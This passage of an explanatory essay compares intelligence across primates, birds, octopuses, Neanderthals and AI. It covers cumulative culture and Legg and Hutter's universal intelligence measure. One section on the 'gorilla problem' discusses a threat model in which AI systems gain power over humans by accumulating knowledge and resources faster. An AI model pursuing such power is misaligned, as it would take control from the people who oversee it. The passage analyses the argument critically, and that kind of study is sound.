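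No lemur passed the social-learning task and only one passed the tool-use task, so Fichtel and colleagues left both tasks out when comparing lemur species with each other. They kept both in the comparison with monkeys and apes, but also reported the causal-reasoning results without the tool-use task. In those results, mouse lemurs were the only species that chimpanzees still significantly outperformed.

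The equal social scores are less impressive than they seem. No lemur, baboon or macaque passed the social-learning task, and the lemurs looked up no more often when the experimenter did than when there was no cue. The lemurs did well at choosing the cup a person was trying to reach, with ring-tailed lemurs right 84% of the time, and both lemurs and monkeys beat the apes. But an animal can pass this task by going wherever the hand moves, without understanding what the person wants.

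Small samples, such as the five baboons, also make differences hard to detect. Many tasks offered only two or three cups, so animals choosing at random still got food half or a third of the time. When other researchers gave marmosets and squirrel monkeys a memory task with nine options instead of two, the monkeys remembered better, presumably because guessing was less likely to get them food. The battery also tests what animals do spontaneously, whereas many experiments in the laboratory meta-analysis measured how well animals learned over many trials. Apes could therefore have a large learning advantage that hardly appears in the battery's results.

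### Brain size as a shortcut

Brain size would be a convenient substitute for all this testing because researchers can measure it from a skull. Reader and colleagues compared their *G* scores with four brain measures. The volume of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that is especially large in primates, accounted for 55% of the variance in *G*, but only 19% after a correction for ancestry. Two ratios between parts of the brain accounted for 25% and 27% after the same correction. The fourth measure, the size of the neocortex relative to the size predicted from the rest of the brain, had no significant relationship with *G*.

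Large animals tend to have large brains, so many researchers have preferred the encephalization quotient (EQ), which the psychologist Harry Jerison made popular in the 1970s. It divides an animal's brain mass by the mass expected for a mammal of its size. With both masses in grams, the usual formula is

EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3))

An EQ of 1 is average. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed another approach, dissolving brain tissue into a uniform soup and counting the cell nuclei in samples of it. The table's figures are approximate, and those for gorilla neurons are estimates.

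| | Brain | Body | EQ | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,350 g | 65 kg | 7.0 | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Gorilla | 500 g | 105 kg | 1.9 | 33 billion | 9 billion |
| Capuchin | 71 g | 3.1 kg | 2.8 | 4 billion | 1 billion |
| African elephant | 4,600 g | 5,000 kg | 1.3 | 257 billion | 6 billion |

EQ puts the capuchin above the gorilla, while the other measures put the gorilla far ahead. Great apes as a group did better than New World monkeys in the laboratory studies, which also favours the gorilla. Deaner's group reported in 2007 that absolute brain size predicted their laboratory rankings better than EQ did. EQ also depends on body weight, so if a capuchin doubled its weight by overeating, its EQ would fall by 37% with no change in its brain.

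Absolute brain size is also a problematic measure, because an elephant's brain is more than three times as heavy as a human's and has three times as many neurons. About 98% of those neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, perhaps including the trunk's. Counting only neurons in the cortex puts humans back on top of this table. But a long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex by one count, more than twice the human figure here. And if we choose a measure because it ranks humans first, the ranking isn't evidence that they should be first.

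### Crows and octopuses

Brain mass looks even less reliable when birds are included. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams, but its pallium, which performs many of the functions of a mammal's cortex, has about as many neurons as a capuchin's cortex. Pika and colleagues (2020) gave eight hand-raised ravens a version of the primate battery, and the ravens did about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans except on spatial tasks. Four parrot species did badly on the battery, but Fichtel and colleagues suggest that the parrots may have been guessing or that some tasks didn't suit their bodies.

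Across bird species, innovation, tool use and learning are positively correlated, much as they are across primates. But in a commentary on Burkart and colleagues, Andrew Buskell and Marta Halina cite experiments on grackles and New Caledonian crows in which flexible behaviour was not associated with innovation, problem-solving skill or brain size. A factor for birds may therefore measure a different mixture of abilities from a factor for primates, and a score on one cannot be converted into a score on the other.

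Octopuses are even harder to place. They have around 500 million neurons, most of them in their arms, so comparing only brains leaves out much of the nervous system. Buskell and Halina note that octopuses solve problems, recognise individuals and perhaps imitate, although they live mostly alone. The social half of the primate battery would be a strange test for such an animal, but leaving it out would change what the total score means.

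The evidence supports ranking great apes above most other primates in learning and flexible problem-solving, at least in visual tasks. It does not support a fixed order of Old World monkeys, New World monkeys and prosimians, because the groups overlap. Capuchins, for example, are New World monkeys but can outrank many Old World monkeys. Some broader comparisons are also safe. Arden and Zietsch think raccoons obviously have more general abilities than koalas, even though they warn that "a smart elephant makes a lousy bat". But no common set of tests yet ranks ravens against chimpanzees, or octopuses against either.

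## Humans over the last hundred thousand years

Humans may not have been the most intelligent species 100,000 years ago, even if they are today, because their closest rivals have since died out. Neanderthals lived from Portugal to the Altai mountains in central Asia. Denisovans, a related group known mostly from DNA, lived further east. *Homo floresiensis*, a small species with a brain about as big as a chimpanzee's, lived on the Indonesian island of Flores.

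*Homo sapiens* lived mainly in Africa, but some groups had settled at the eastern end of the Mediterranean. *Neandertal Demise* (Villa and Roebroeks, 2014) reports that the people of the Skhul and Qafzeh caves, in what is now Israel, buried their dead and used pigments and personal ornaments. Their stone tools belonged to the same broad tradition as Neanderthal tools. An observer at the time would have had little reason to expect either species to take over the planet.

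### Neanderthal brains

Neanderthals had brains about as large as those of people today. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) gives averages of 1,415 ml for 25 Neanderthals, 1,499 ml for 29 *Homo sapiens* from before the end of the last ice age, and 1,330 ml for people now. The Skhul and Qafzeh people averaged 1,556 ml, according to *Human Remains from the Pleistocene-Holocene Transition of Southwest China*. Denisovans probably had large brains too. In 2025 Qiaomei Fu's group identified a skull from Harbin, in north-east China, as Denisovan, and it has room for a brain of about 1,420 ml.

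Researchers who suspect a mental difference therefore tend to look at the shape of the brain. Neanderthal skulls are long and low, while those of *Homo sapiens* are round, and *The shape of the human language-ready brain* attributes the roundness to a pattern of growth unique to modern humans. Neanderthals may also have had a relatively small cerebellum, at the back of the brain. *Reconstructing the Neanderthal brain using computational anatomy* estimated brain volumes by fitting images of modern brains into fossil skulls. These volumes imply that the cerebellum was on average 12.7% as large as the cerebrum, the main part of the brain, in four Neanderthals and 13.8% in two early *Homo sapiens*. But the highest of the six figures, 14.0%, was from a Neanderthal.

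In 2026 a group led by the anthropologist Thomas Schoenemann asked how much the brain differences between Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* could matter. The group compared brain scans of 200 Americans of European descent and 200 Han Chinese people. These two living populations differed more in nine of 13 brain regions than Neanderthals did from *Homo sapiens*. Brain anatomy is also a very weak guide to mental ability in living people. The group estimated that the difference between Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* in the cerebellum would have changed scores for attention or self-control by only 0.14 standard deviations, according to 24tv.ua's *Ученые выяснили нечто важное о умственных способностях неандертальцев*, a Russian-language news report.

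A difference of 0.14 standard deviations is about two points on the IQ scale. If scores in both species followed bell curves of the same width, a randomly chosen *Homo sapiens* would outscore a randomly chosen Neanderthal 54% of the time. *Neanderthals may have been just as smart as modern human peers* (Cottier, 2026) accordingly describes the two ranges of intelligence as largely overlapping. The study removes an argument for Neanderthal inferiority, but it doesn't establish that the two species were equal, because if anatomy is such a weak guide to ability, species with similar brains could still have had different minds.

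Some Neanderthal genes still affect brains today. Hashemi (2026), in *A Gene Variant Inherited From Neanderthals Might Affect Modern Humans' Brain Size*, reports that about 20% of people with European ancestry carry a Neanderthal variant associated with a slightly lower risk of schizophrenia and a smaller occipital lobe, the part of the brain that processes visual information.

### The archaeological dispute

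Archaeologists disagree just as much about behaviour. Villa and Roebroeks note that many attribute the disappearance of the Neanderthals to the superiority of *Homo sapiens*.

To test this view, Villa and Roebroeks examined 11 explanations for the Neanderthals' disappearance, most of which assume that *Homo sapiens* had better language, weapons, hunting methods or social networks. They compared the two species only between 200,000 and 40,000 years ago, so that later cultural progress would not count in favour of *Homo sapiens*. They found no adequate archaeological support for any of the 11 explanations.

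Neanderthals were making glue from birch bark about 200,000 years ago, which meant heating the bark to between 340 and 400°C without letting air reach it. Some researchers took a later glue as a sign of modern abstract reasoning, even though it was made about 70,000 years ago, when people in southern Africa used a mixture of plant gum, beeswax and ochre to attach stone points to handles. Neanderthals also hunted large game, ate birds, rabbits and plants, and wore eagle claws as ornaments. Some of their styles of toolmaking lasted about 30,000 years, which is far less than the 200,000 years critics claimed and not much longer than the 20,000 years that one style lasted in southern Africa.

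Neanderthals may even have replaced *Homo sapiens* in the eastern Mediterranean. The *Homo sapiens* people of Skhul and Qafzeh disappear from the fossil record there about 80,000 years ago, and all known human fossils from then until 47,000 years ago are Neanderthal. *Homo sapiens* may have lived there during that time without anyone having found their bones. But if replacing another species proves greater intelligence, this evidence would suggest that Neanderthals were the more intelligent species.

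The main reason to suspect a real difference between *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals is how widely *Homo sapiens* later spread. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, report that people left Africa between 50,000 and 60,000 years ago, reached Australia by 45,000 years ago and reached the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago. Neanderthals reached neither place in more than 300,000 years. Villa and Roebroeks' cut-off excludes some of this evidence. *Neanderthals as familiar strangers and the human spark* reports that Chris Stringer, a Neanderthal expert who once saw a major gap in behaviour between the two species, said in 2014 that new finds had narrowed the gap but not closed it.

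Population size might account for some of the gap. *On the antiquity of language* puts the Neanderthal population of Europe at about a tenth of the *Homo sapiens* population that followed it, and a small, scattered population has fewer people to invent things or preserve skills. Artefacts also show only what their makers did, so the absence of an invention is weak evidence that they were incapable of it, for the same reason that an animal's failure on a test is weak evidence that it lacks an ability.

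Neanderthals could have disappeared without being at any disadvantage. Science and Culture Today's *More Evidence Neanderthals Were Intellectually Advanced* (2026) quotes Schoenemann's group on a model in which small groups of *Homo sapiens* repeatedly join Neanderthal populations and interbreed with them. In the model, almost all the distinctive Neanderthal DNA disappears within 10,000 to 30,000 years. Cottier, however, says the two groups coexisted for only a few thousand years, so either contact lasted longer in some places or something else made the DNA disappear faster.

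The date in the claim is doubtful because nobody has shown that *Homo sapiens* was more intelligent than Neanderthals 100,000 years ago. The claim is easier to defend for the last 40,000 years, partly because the Neanderthals had died out by then.

### More power with the same brains

Human power has grown enormously since then, but human brains have not. According to Tattersall and colleagues' figures, the average brain has shrunk by 11% since the ice age. People began farming only about 12,000 years ago and writing only about 5,000 years ago. If individual intelligence alone explained human power, humans should have gained that power when their brains evolved.

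The way brains work might have changed without a change in their size. The archaeologist Richard Klein suggested that a genetic mutation completed the modern brain before people spread out of Africa. Tattersall and colleagues think the invention of language led an already capable brain to start thinking in symbols. Either event might help explain the spread out of Africa, but both happened far too early to explain farming, writing or steam engines on their own.

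Boyd and colleagues argue that the missing factor is cumulative culture. They accept that the average human is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning and reasoning about causes, but they argue that nobody is intelligent enough to work out alone how to survive in even one habitat.

On King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, average winter temperatures are between −25 and −35°C. The Inuit who lived there needed tailored caribou-skin clothes, several layers of footwear, snow houses and lamps that burned seal fat. To catch a seal, a hunter had to find its breathing hole under the snow, check by smell that the hole was still in use, probe its shape with a curved piece of antler and cover it again, leaving a bit of down over the opening. When the down moved, he drove in a harpoon with a detachable head on a line. The Inuit had no suitable wood for long bows, so they made short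 ones and strengthened them with woven sinew.

### Stranded explorers and lost kayaks

European explorers tested this argument by accident. In 1846 two British ships under Sir John Franklin became stuck in the ice at King William Island. Franklin had a select crew, a large library and food for three years. When the food ran short, the men abandoned the ships, and all of them died of hunger, scurvy and perhaps lead poisoning from the tins. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived there for centuries, and their name for the main harbour means "lots of fat". In 1903 the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen arrived and spent two winters there. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothes, hunt seals and handle dog sleds, and he and his crew survived.

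The comparison is imperfect, because Franklin's expedition had 129 men to feed and Amundsen's had seven. Still, Franklin's men had the same kind of brain as the Netsilik and about two years to work out how to survive in the Arctic. Their deaths are good evidence that intelligence is not enough without local knowledge, but not that intelligence was unimportant.

The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a clearer case because they lost knowledge without moving. In the 1820s an epidemic seems to have killed many of their older and more knowledgeable members. The survivors had no kayaks, bows or fishing spears, so they could not hunt caribou and caught few fish, though the streams were full of them. They remembered that these tools had existed but could not make them. About 40 years later, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population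 grew. A change in inborn intelligence can hardly explain either the loss or the recovery.

However, copying can spread through a population without making it better off. Suppose the right behaviour for the current environment is worth 10 points and the effort of working it out subtracts 3, so people who learn for themselves end up with 7. While imitators are rare, they get nearly 10, so imitation spreads. But as more people copy from other copiers, more of what they learn is out of date. Imitation stops spreading when imitators also average 7, and the population is then no better off than before anyone copied.

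Boyd and colleagues conclude that social learning helps a population adapt only if it also improves the supply of good information. It can do this by letting people learn for themselves when that is easy and copy when it is hard. Each generation can also make small improvements to what it inherited, and learners can combine features from several successful people. Someone might copy one hunter's bow and another hunter's way of attaching the sinew, and end up with a better bow than either hunter's without knowing why it is better.

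Many useful practices survive without anyone understanding them. In Fiji, taboos stop pregnant women from eating kinds of seafood that are likely to contain toxins, but women give different reasons for following the same taboos. When children see an adult open a puzzle box, they copy even the steps that seem unnecessary. Chimpanzees mostly skip these steps and so open the box more efficiently, but a learner who skips every step that seems pointless would also miss useful steps whose purpose is hard to see.

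### The dispute over Tasmania

Tasmania became the best-known supposed case of a society losing its technology. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, and in 2004 Joseph Henrich argued that Tasmanians then lost complex skills because too few people were left to learn from. In his model everyone copies the most skilled person of the previous generation, usually with some loss. The average skill changes in each generation by

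−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

where *α* is the typical loss in copying, *β* is how much learners vary and *N* is the number of people who share knowledge. A large population is more likely to include a learner who does better than the person everyone copied. If *α* is seven times *β*, skill improves in populations above about 620 people and declines in smaller ones. A population of 4,000 would gain 1.9*β* per generation, but if it shrank to 400 it would lose 0.4*β*. Skills that are harder to copy have a larger *α*, so they need more people to sustain them.

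Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and the example. Bone points are the only kind of artefact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. They made them by breaking a bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. They went on making bark canoes, woven baskets and waterproof shelters, which were all harder to make. Vaesen and colleagues also argue that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents, not from the best expert. They found eight studies that allowed for other influences when testing whether larger populations have more complex cultures. Two found the predicted relationship and six did not.

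Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the original paper had already covered learning from parents. If people copy the best expert only some of the time, skill changes more slowly, but the critical population stays the same. They also objected that several of the negative studies counted only local residents, although people share knowledge with neighbouring groups. Islands avoid some of this problem, and *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* reports that islands with small populations had simpler tools around the time of early European contact. But when people designed paper planes in an experiment for *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, flight distances improved over generations only if each person saw one earlier design, not two or four. Seeing more designs may have overloaded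 their memory.

Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and said that little in their theory depended on it. Vaesen and colleagues wrote in *Reply to Henrich et al* (2016) that they had never denied that population size matters, and disputed only that it explains the archaeological record. Tasmania is therefore a poor example, but the case for cumulative culture holds without it. The stranded explorers and the Polar Inuit support the claim that individuals cannot reinvent what a society knows, regardless of how many people a society needs to preserve that knowledge.

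### Reasoning and culture together

In *The cognitive niche*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) gives individual reasoning a much larger role. Plants and animals have defences such as poison and speed, which take many generations to evolve. People can work out ways around them in one lifetime, such as building traps or soaking a plant to remove its toxins. Pinker argues that reasoning, language and cooperation evolved together because each made the others more useful. A discovery is worth more if a hunter can describe it to others. The hunter still has the knowledge after sharing it, and so can help a potential ally while giving up little.

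Pinker's example is an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, described by the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon. The hunters filled the burrow with smoke, sealed the other exits where it escaped and listened at the ground for movement. They dug several holes that missed the tunnel. Then one man tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it so that the others could hear where the knot was. They dug there and found the armadillo. Some of the method came from earlier generations, and the hunters improvised the rest.

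Boyd and colleagues' account fits the Fijian taboos, and Pinker's fits the vine. Both can be right about their own examples, since people inherit much that they don't understand and sometimes improve it by thinking. Pinker's account explains less about the period since the ice age, because people could already reason and talk long before they farmed.

Individual intelligence is still part of the explanation, because people must be able to learn from their culture, and the ability to learn is part of intelligence in the broad sense. A troop of chimpanzees living beside the Netsilik would not have learned to make harpoons. On the primate test battery, toddlers outdid chimpanzees on social tasks but not on physical ones. In *The origins of human cumulative culture* (2022), Migliano and Vinicius argue that accurate copying, teaching and innovation evolved as adaptations to the social life of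 hunter-gatherers. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* describes how individual learning, creativity and selective imitation drive cultural change. Over many generations, people of modest intelligence can develop things that even a genius could not invent alone.

Whether to credit intelligence or culture therefore depends partly on how intelligence is defined. If the word covers the capacity to learn from others, intelligence helped make cumulative culture possible. But that capacity was probably much the same 50,000 years ago as 5,000 years ago, so it does not explain why the later people could do so much more.

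### The gorilla problem

This matters for a well-known argument about AI. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared humanity's position, if it builds machines more intelligent than itself, to that of gorillas today. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called this the gorilla problem in *Human Compatible* (2019). The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas.
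2. Humans have this power because they are more intelligent.
3. Anything more intelligent than humans would have similar power over humans.
4. AI may become more intelligent than humans.
5. The fate of humans may therefore come to depend more on AI than on humans.

The first premise has only recently become true. The writer David Chapman argues that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. That may be too strong for the later part of the period, since Pinker notes that prehistoric people probably wiped out many large animals when they entered new regions. But having a brain like a modern human's clearly did not give people control over other apes straight away.

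If the second premise refers to the intelligence of individuals, it leaves out most of what separates a modern logging company from a band of ice-age hunters. It is much more plausible if it refers to the intelligence of the species together with its accumulated knowledge, but then the third premise has to be about AI's collective power as well.

The third premise generalises from a single case, and other animals do not fit the pattern. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online discussion, points out that chimpanzees are presumably more intelligent than leopards but don't control them, and are sometimes killed by them. Its opening post suggests that humans prevail because they have crossed some threshold, not because they are further along a scale. One reply identifies the threshold as cumulative culture. On that view, a species either accumulates knowledge or it doesn't, so AI could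 only accumulate knowledge faster than humans, not differ from them in the way humans differ from chimpanzees.

A large enough difference in speed could still matter a lot. Training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, while copying a trained AI system might take minutes. Another participant imagines waking up for only one day a month while everyone else lives normally, and expects to be overwhelmed by events after a few such days.

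Human history is also a reason not to take much comfort from the threshold. Farmers from the Near East reached Europe about 7,500 years ago and gradually displaced hunter-gatherers who, as Villa and Roebroeks stress, were not cognitively inferior. Both groups had cumulative culture, but what the farmers had accumulated could feed more people, and that was enough to shift power to them. AI systems might likewise gain power over people by accumulating knowledge and resources faster, even if no single system was more intelligent than the best humans.

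The better reasoner also does not always win. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel will beat a rational opponent, whose best option is then to swerve. A more intelligent driver could use the same trick, but it would not help if the other driver had already done it.

So intelligence alone does not lead to power. Franklin's crew lacked knowledge, and ice-age hunters lacked the tools and institutions of later societies. A very capable AI with no access to money, machines or people would also have little power. These objections weaken the analogy with gorillas, but they don't show that AI would lack what it needed. People already give AI systems much of the knowledge and equipment that early humans took tens of thousands of years to build up.

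### Individual and collective intelligence

If human power is mostly collective, comparing AI with one person might be a mistake. An article in The Conversation, where academics write for the public, argued this in February 2026. Most claims that AI is surpassing human intelligence rest on tests of what one person can do, such as passing an exam or writing an essay. But human achievements come from shared language, institutions and learning across generations, and groups can outperform their most capable members. The article calls the comparison a category error because AI systems process information in isolation and do not take part in a culture.

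One person is a poor substitute for the species. AI systems learn from online content, and about 80% of it is in just ten of the more than 7,000 languages people speak, so they miss much of what humanity knows. That is a fair objection to calling a chatbot the sum of human knowledge, but an individual human misses far more of it.

AI systems also learn from human culture, through the text they train on, so humans' reliance on culture does not show that AI is unlikely to surpass human intelligence. One participant in the discussion of chimpanzees doubts that a language model would have been much use in 1950, even with modern code and computers, because there was no internet to train it on. But needing other people's knowledge does not distinguish AI from humans, since Franklin's men were also helpless without the right culture.

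AI systems don't always work in isolation either. Developers now run teams of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, and have them divide up the work and check one another's results. AI systems have also solved open problems in mathematics, and people and later AI systems can build on the solutions. Whether this counts as taking part in a culture depends on how much shared experience and moral understanding a culture requires. The article treats both as essential, but a group can accumulate knowledge whether or not it counts as a culture.

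A fair comparison would match the two sides in size and access to knowledge. Researchers could compare one AI system with a person who has a library and the internet, or a team of AI agents with a team of specialists who have the same time and budget. Comparing all AI systems with all of humanity would be much harder, because people use AI in their work and AI systems rely on people for data, electricity and repairs.

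## Measuring success at goals across all environments

A comparison is fairer when it matches people and machines in numbers and knowledge, but someone still has to choose the tasks, and people tend to choose tasks that matter to people. Legg and Hutter tried to avoid this by defining intelligence without reference to any species, so that one scale could cover humans, dogs, flies, robots and programs without bodies. They started from their short definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gave each part a mathematical meaning.

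### Agents, environments and rewards

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent can be a person pressing keys.

One of their examples is a game with two coins. In each round the agent guesses whether zero, one or two heads will come up, and gets a reward if it is right. With fair coins the best strategy is to always guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, an agent that keeps count will learn to guess zero or two instead.

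Rewards are useful because a tester can't explain a task in words to a dog, or assume that a program understands language. But the agent then has to discover what the task is as well as how to do it, and the tester can't tell from a low score which it failed to do. People and programs may also differ in how closely they pursue the reward. Chen points out that in a puzzle game, a program may pursue only the score, while a person may give up some points to enjoy the game more.

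### The formula

Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent as

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

- *π* is the agent and Υ(*π*) is its score.
- *μ* is an environment. The sum (Σ) covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(*μ*) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

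There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They note that IQ tests rely on it too. The usual answer to "2, 4, 6, 8, ?" is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. They want a test that rewards agents, on average, for using the principle correctly.

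*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights. The objection has some force, because Occam's razor helps an agent guess which environment it is in, and it doesn't follow that success in a simple environment matters more than success in a complicated one.

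The formula ranks some simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score because it can only play chess. If the shortest description of chess took 1,000 bits, perfect play would add less than 10^(−300) to its score. Legg and Hutter compare it with a basic learner that records which action has earned the best reward after each observation and usually repeats that action. This learner scores higher because it earns some reward in a huge number of environments. A version that remembers two steps instead of one generally scores higher still, because it can also exploit patterns such as a reward for alternating between two buttons.

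AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had already defined and that no computer could run, has the highest possible score. It considers every environment consistent with what it has seen, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward over the whole future.

### A case with three environments

Suppose there are only three environments, and their shortest descriptions take 1, 2 and 3 bits. Their weights are then 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A specialist gets the full reward in the first environment and nothing in the others, while a generalist gets some reward in all three.

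| | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Reward in environment 3 | Score if *K* is 1, 2, 3 | Score if *K* is 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Generalist | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.6 |

The generalist's first score is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.45, so the specialist wins by 0.05. This is an odd result for a measure of general ability, since the specialist fails completely in two of the three environments. It wins because the simplest environment has more weight than the other two combined.

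But the length of a description depends on the language. A description of chess is much shorter in a language with a single word for the game than in one where the rules have to be spelled out. If the same three environments take 3, 2 and 1 bits to describe in another language, the specialist's score falls to 0.125 and the generalist's rises to 0.6, even though neither agent has changed.

### The choice of reference machine

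Legg and Hutter's measure uses the language of a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Any such machine can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so switching machines changes *K* by no more than a fixed number of bits, however complicated the environment is. But a change of 10 bits can multiply or divide a weight by 1,024, and in the case above, two bits were enough to reverse the ranking.

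Legg and Hutter acknowledged this problem in 2007, but expected it to make little difference to very intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score as close as you like to the maximum. They also proved that an AIXI designed for one machine can score close to the minimum on another.

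One of their constructions shows how this can happen. Suppose a reference machine gives 99.9% of the total weight to a single environment, where an agent gets the full reward forever if its first action is "left" and nothing forever if its first action is "right". On a scale from 0 to 1, every agent that starts with "left" scores at least 0.999 and every agent that starts with "right" scores at most 0.001, whatever else it can do. If AIXI starts with "right", it gets one of the lowest scores.

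Leike and Hutter agree that such machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they imitate one another, but the calculation had no solution. Another idea is to allow only machines with a short translation to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. Small differences also matter, because giving one environment a very short description and making every other description about 10 bits longer is enough to produce the 99.9% machine.

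The choice of machine matters much less for prediction. A program that predicts a sequence sees the right answer after every guess, so a bad choice of machine causes only a limited number of extra mistakes. An agent sees only the results of its own actions, so if its reference machine makes it expect disaster from every action but one, it may never try the others and learn that they are safe.

Dominance doesn't depend on weights, but Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. For any agent, there is an environment that rewards its particular choices and punishes different ones. Even AIXI doesn't dominate an agent that does nothing. Any ranking of agents across all these environments therefore has to depend on how they are weighted.

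### What the no-free-lunch theorems show

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published the "no free lunch" theorems, which seem to rule out general intelligence. Roughly, the theorems show that all methods of searching for a solution do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally.

A similar result holds for prediction. Suppose a program is given two digits, each 0 or 1, and has to guess the third. There are eight possible three-digit sequences. After any first two digits, one sequence continues with 0 and one with 1, so every guessing rule, such as "repeat the last digit" or "switch to the other digit", is right in exactly four of the eight.

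Some critics concluded that universal intelligence was impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that the theorems assume equal weights, which their measure doesn't use. If 000 and 111 each count twice because they are simpler, "repeat" gets 6 out of a total weight of 10 and "switch" gets 4.

This reply is correct. The theorems show that one agent can be better than another on average only if some problems count more than others. They don't show that all agents are equally intelligent, or that no agent can learn well in a world with regular patterns. Hibbard (2008) proved a no-free-lunch result for a version of Legg and Hutter's measure with finite machines, and argued that the original measure is biased unless the reference machine is constrained in some way.

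The real world has regular patterns, which is a good reason not to weight all environments equally. It is also a reason to give more weight to environments like the ones agents will actually face, which may not be the ones with the shortest descriptions. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that agents with built-in knowledge of Earth can do better than AIXI in such environments. For example, people would rather ride in a car driven by Google's self-driving system than by AIXI, even though AIXI would do better in environments unrelated to driving.

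Humans have a similar advantage on Earth, since much of the brain is specialised for processing information from human senses. Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would score much higher on their measure than some machine learning algorithms, and said that finding out would require experiments.

### Turning the definition into a test

Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because *K* is not computable. To prove that a program is the shortest description of something, you have to rule out every shorter program, but there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish. Legg and Hutter did not consider this a flaw in the definition, since a definition can be clear even if tests only estimate what it defines. Legg and Veness (2011) looked for a practical approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

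One solution is to count a program's running time as well as its length, which makes complexity computable. José Hernández-Orallo had already used this method in the late 1990s for a test of letter sequences. The sequence "a, d, g, j" has a complexity of 9, and the next letter is m. The sequence "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" has a complexity of 12, and the next letter is g, because the sequence alternates between a series that runs backwards (a, z, y, x) and one that skips forwards (a, c, e). People's scores correlated strongly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. But the test measured only prediction, and a fairly simple program built for IQ questions could do well on it.

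A test based on Legg and Hutter's measure also needs a sample of environments. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, in *Measuring universal intelligence*, calculated that about 16 environments, each with a description of four bits or less, would carry about 95% of the weight. The score would depend almost entirely on trivial tasks, so an agent that was brilliant at hard tasks but bad at simple ones would do poorly. A long description doesn't guarantee a hard task. For example, the interesting part of an environment might appear only after one particular series of 20 choices, each between two options. An agent that chooses at random has about a one in a million chance of reaching it.

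In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed a test that would adjust its difficulty to the subject, work for subjects of any speed, and give a rough score whenever the tester stopped it. They required that random behaviour score zero on average in every environment, so that a subject could not score high just because an environment rewarded almost any behaviour.

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave a simplified version to 20 people from a university department and to a program called Q-learning. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that estimates how much reward each action will bring in each situation. The test worked as follows:

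1. The subject moved between cells on a screen. There were seven environments, with three to nine cells each.
2. Two characters, Good and Evil, also moved between the cells, and each repeated a fixed pattern. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited, and Evil left negative ones.
3. The subject could see both characters but did not know which was which. The symbols for them had no obvious meaning, so that people could not use what they already knew.
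4. The subject had 20 moves in the smallest environment and 80 in the largest, or 350 in total. The score was the average reward per move, between −1 and 1.

Q-learning averaged 0.259 and people averaged 0.237, a difference that was not statistically significant. The published statistics imply a margin of error of about 0.07, so people might be slightly better or somewhat worse than the program. Both tended to do worse when the characters' patterns were more complex, but the correlation was weaker for people (−0.26) than for the program (−0.44).

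Insa-Cabrera and colleagues took the result as evidence that the test was not general enough, rather than that Q-learning was as intelligent as a person, because they did not consider the algorithm very intelligent. They had given the program an advantage by trying 400 combinations of settings on similar environments and choosing a good one. People had an advantage too, since they could carry over what they learned from one environment to the next, while the program started afresh each time.

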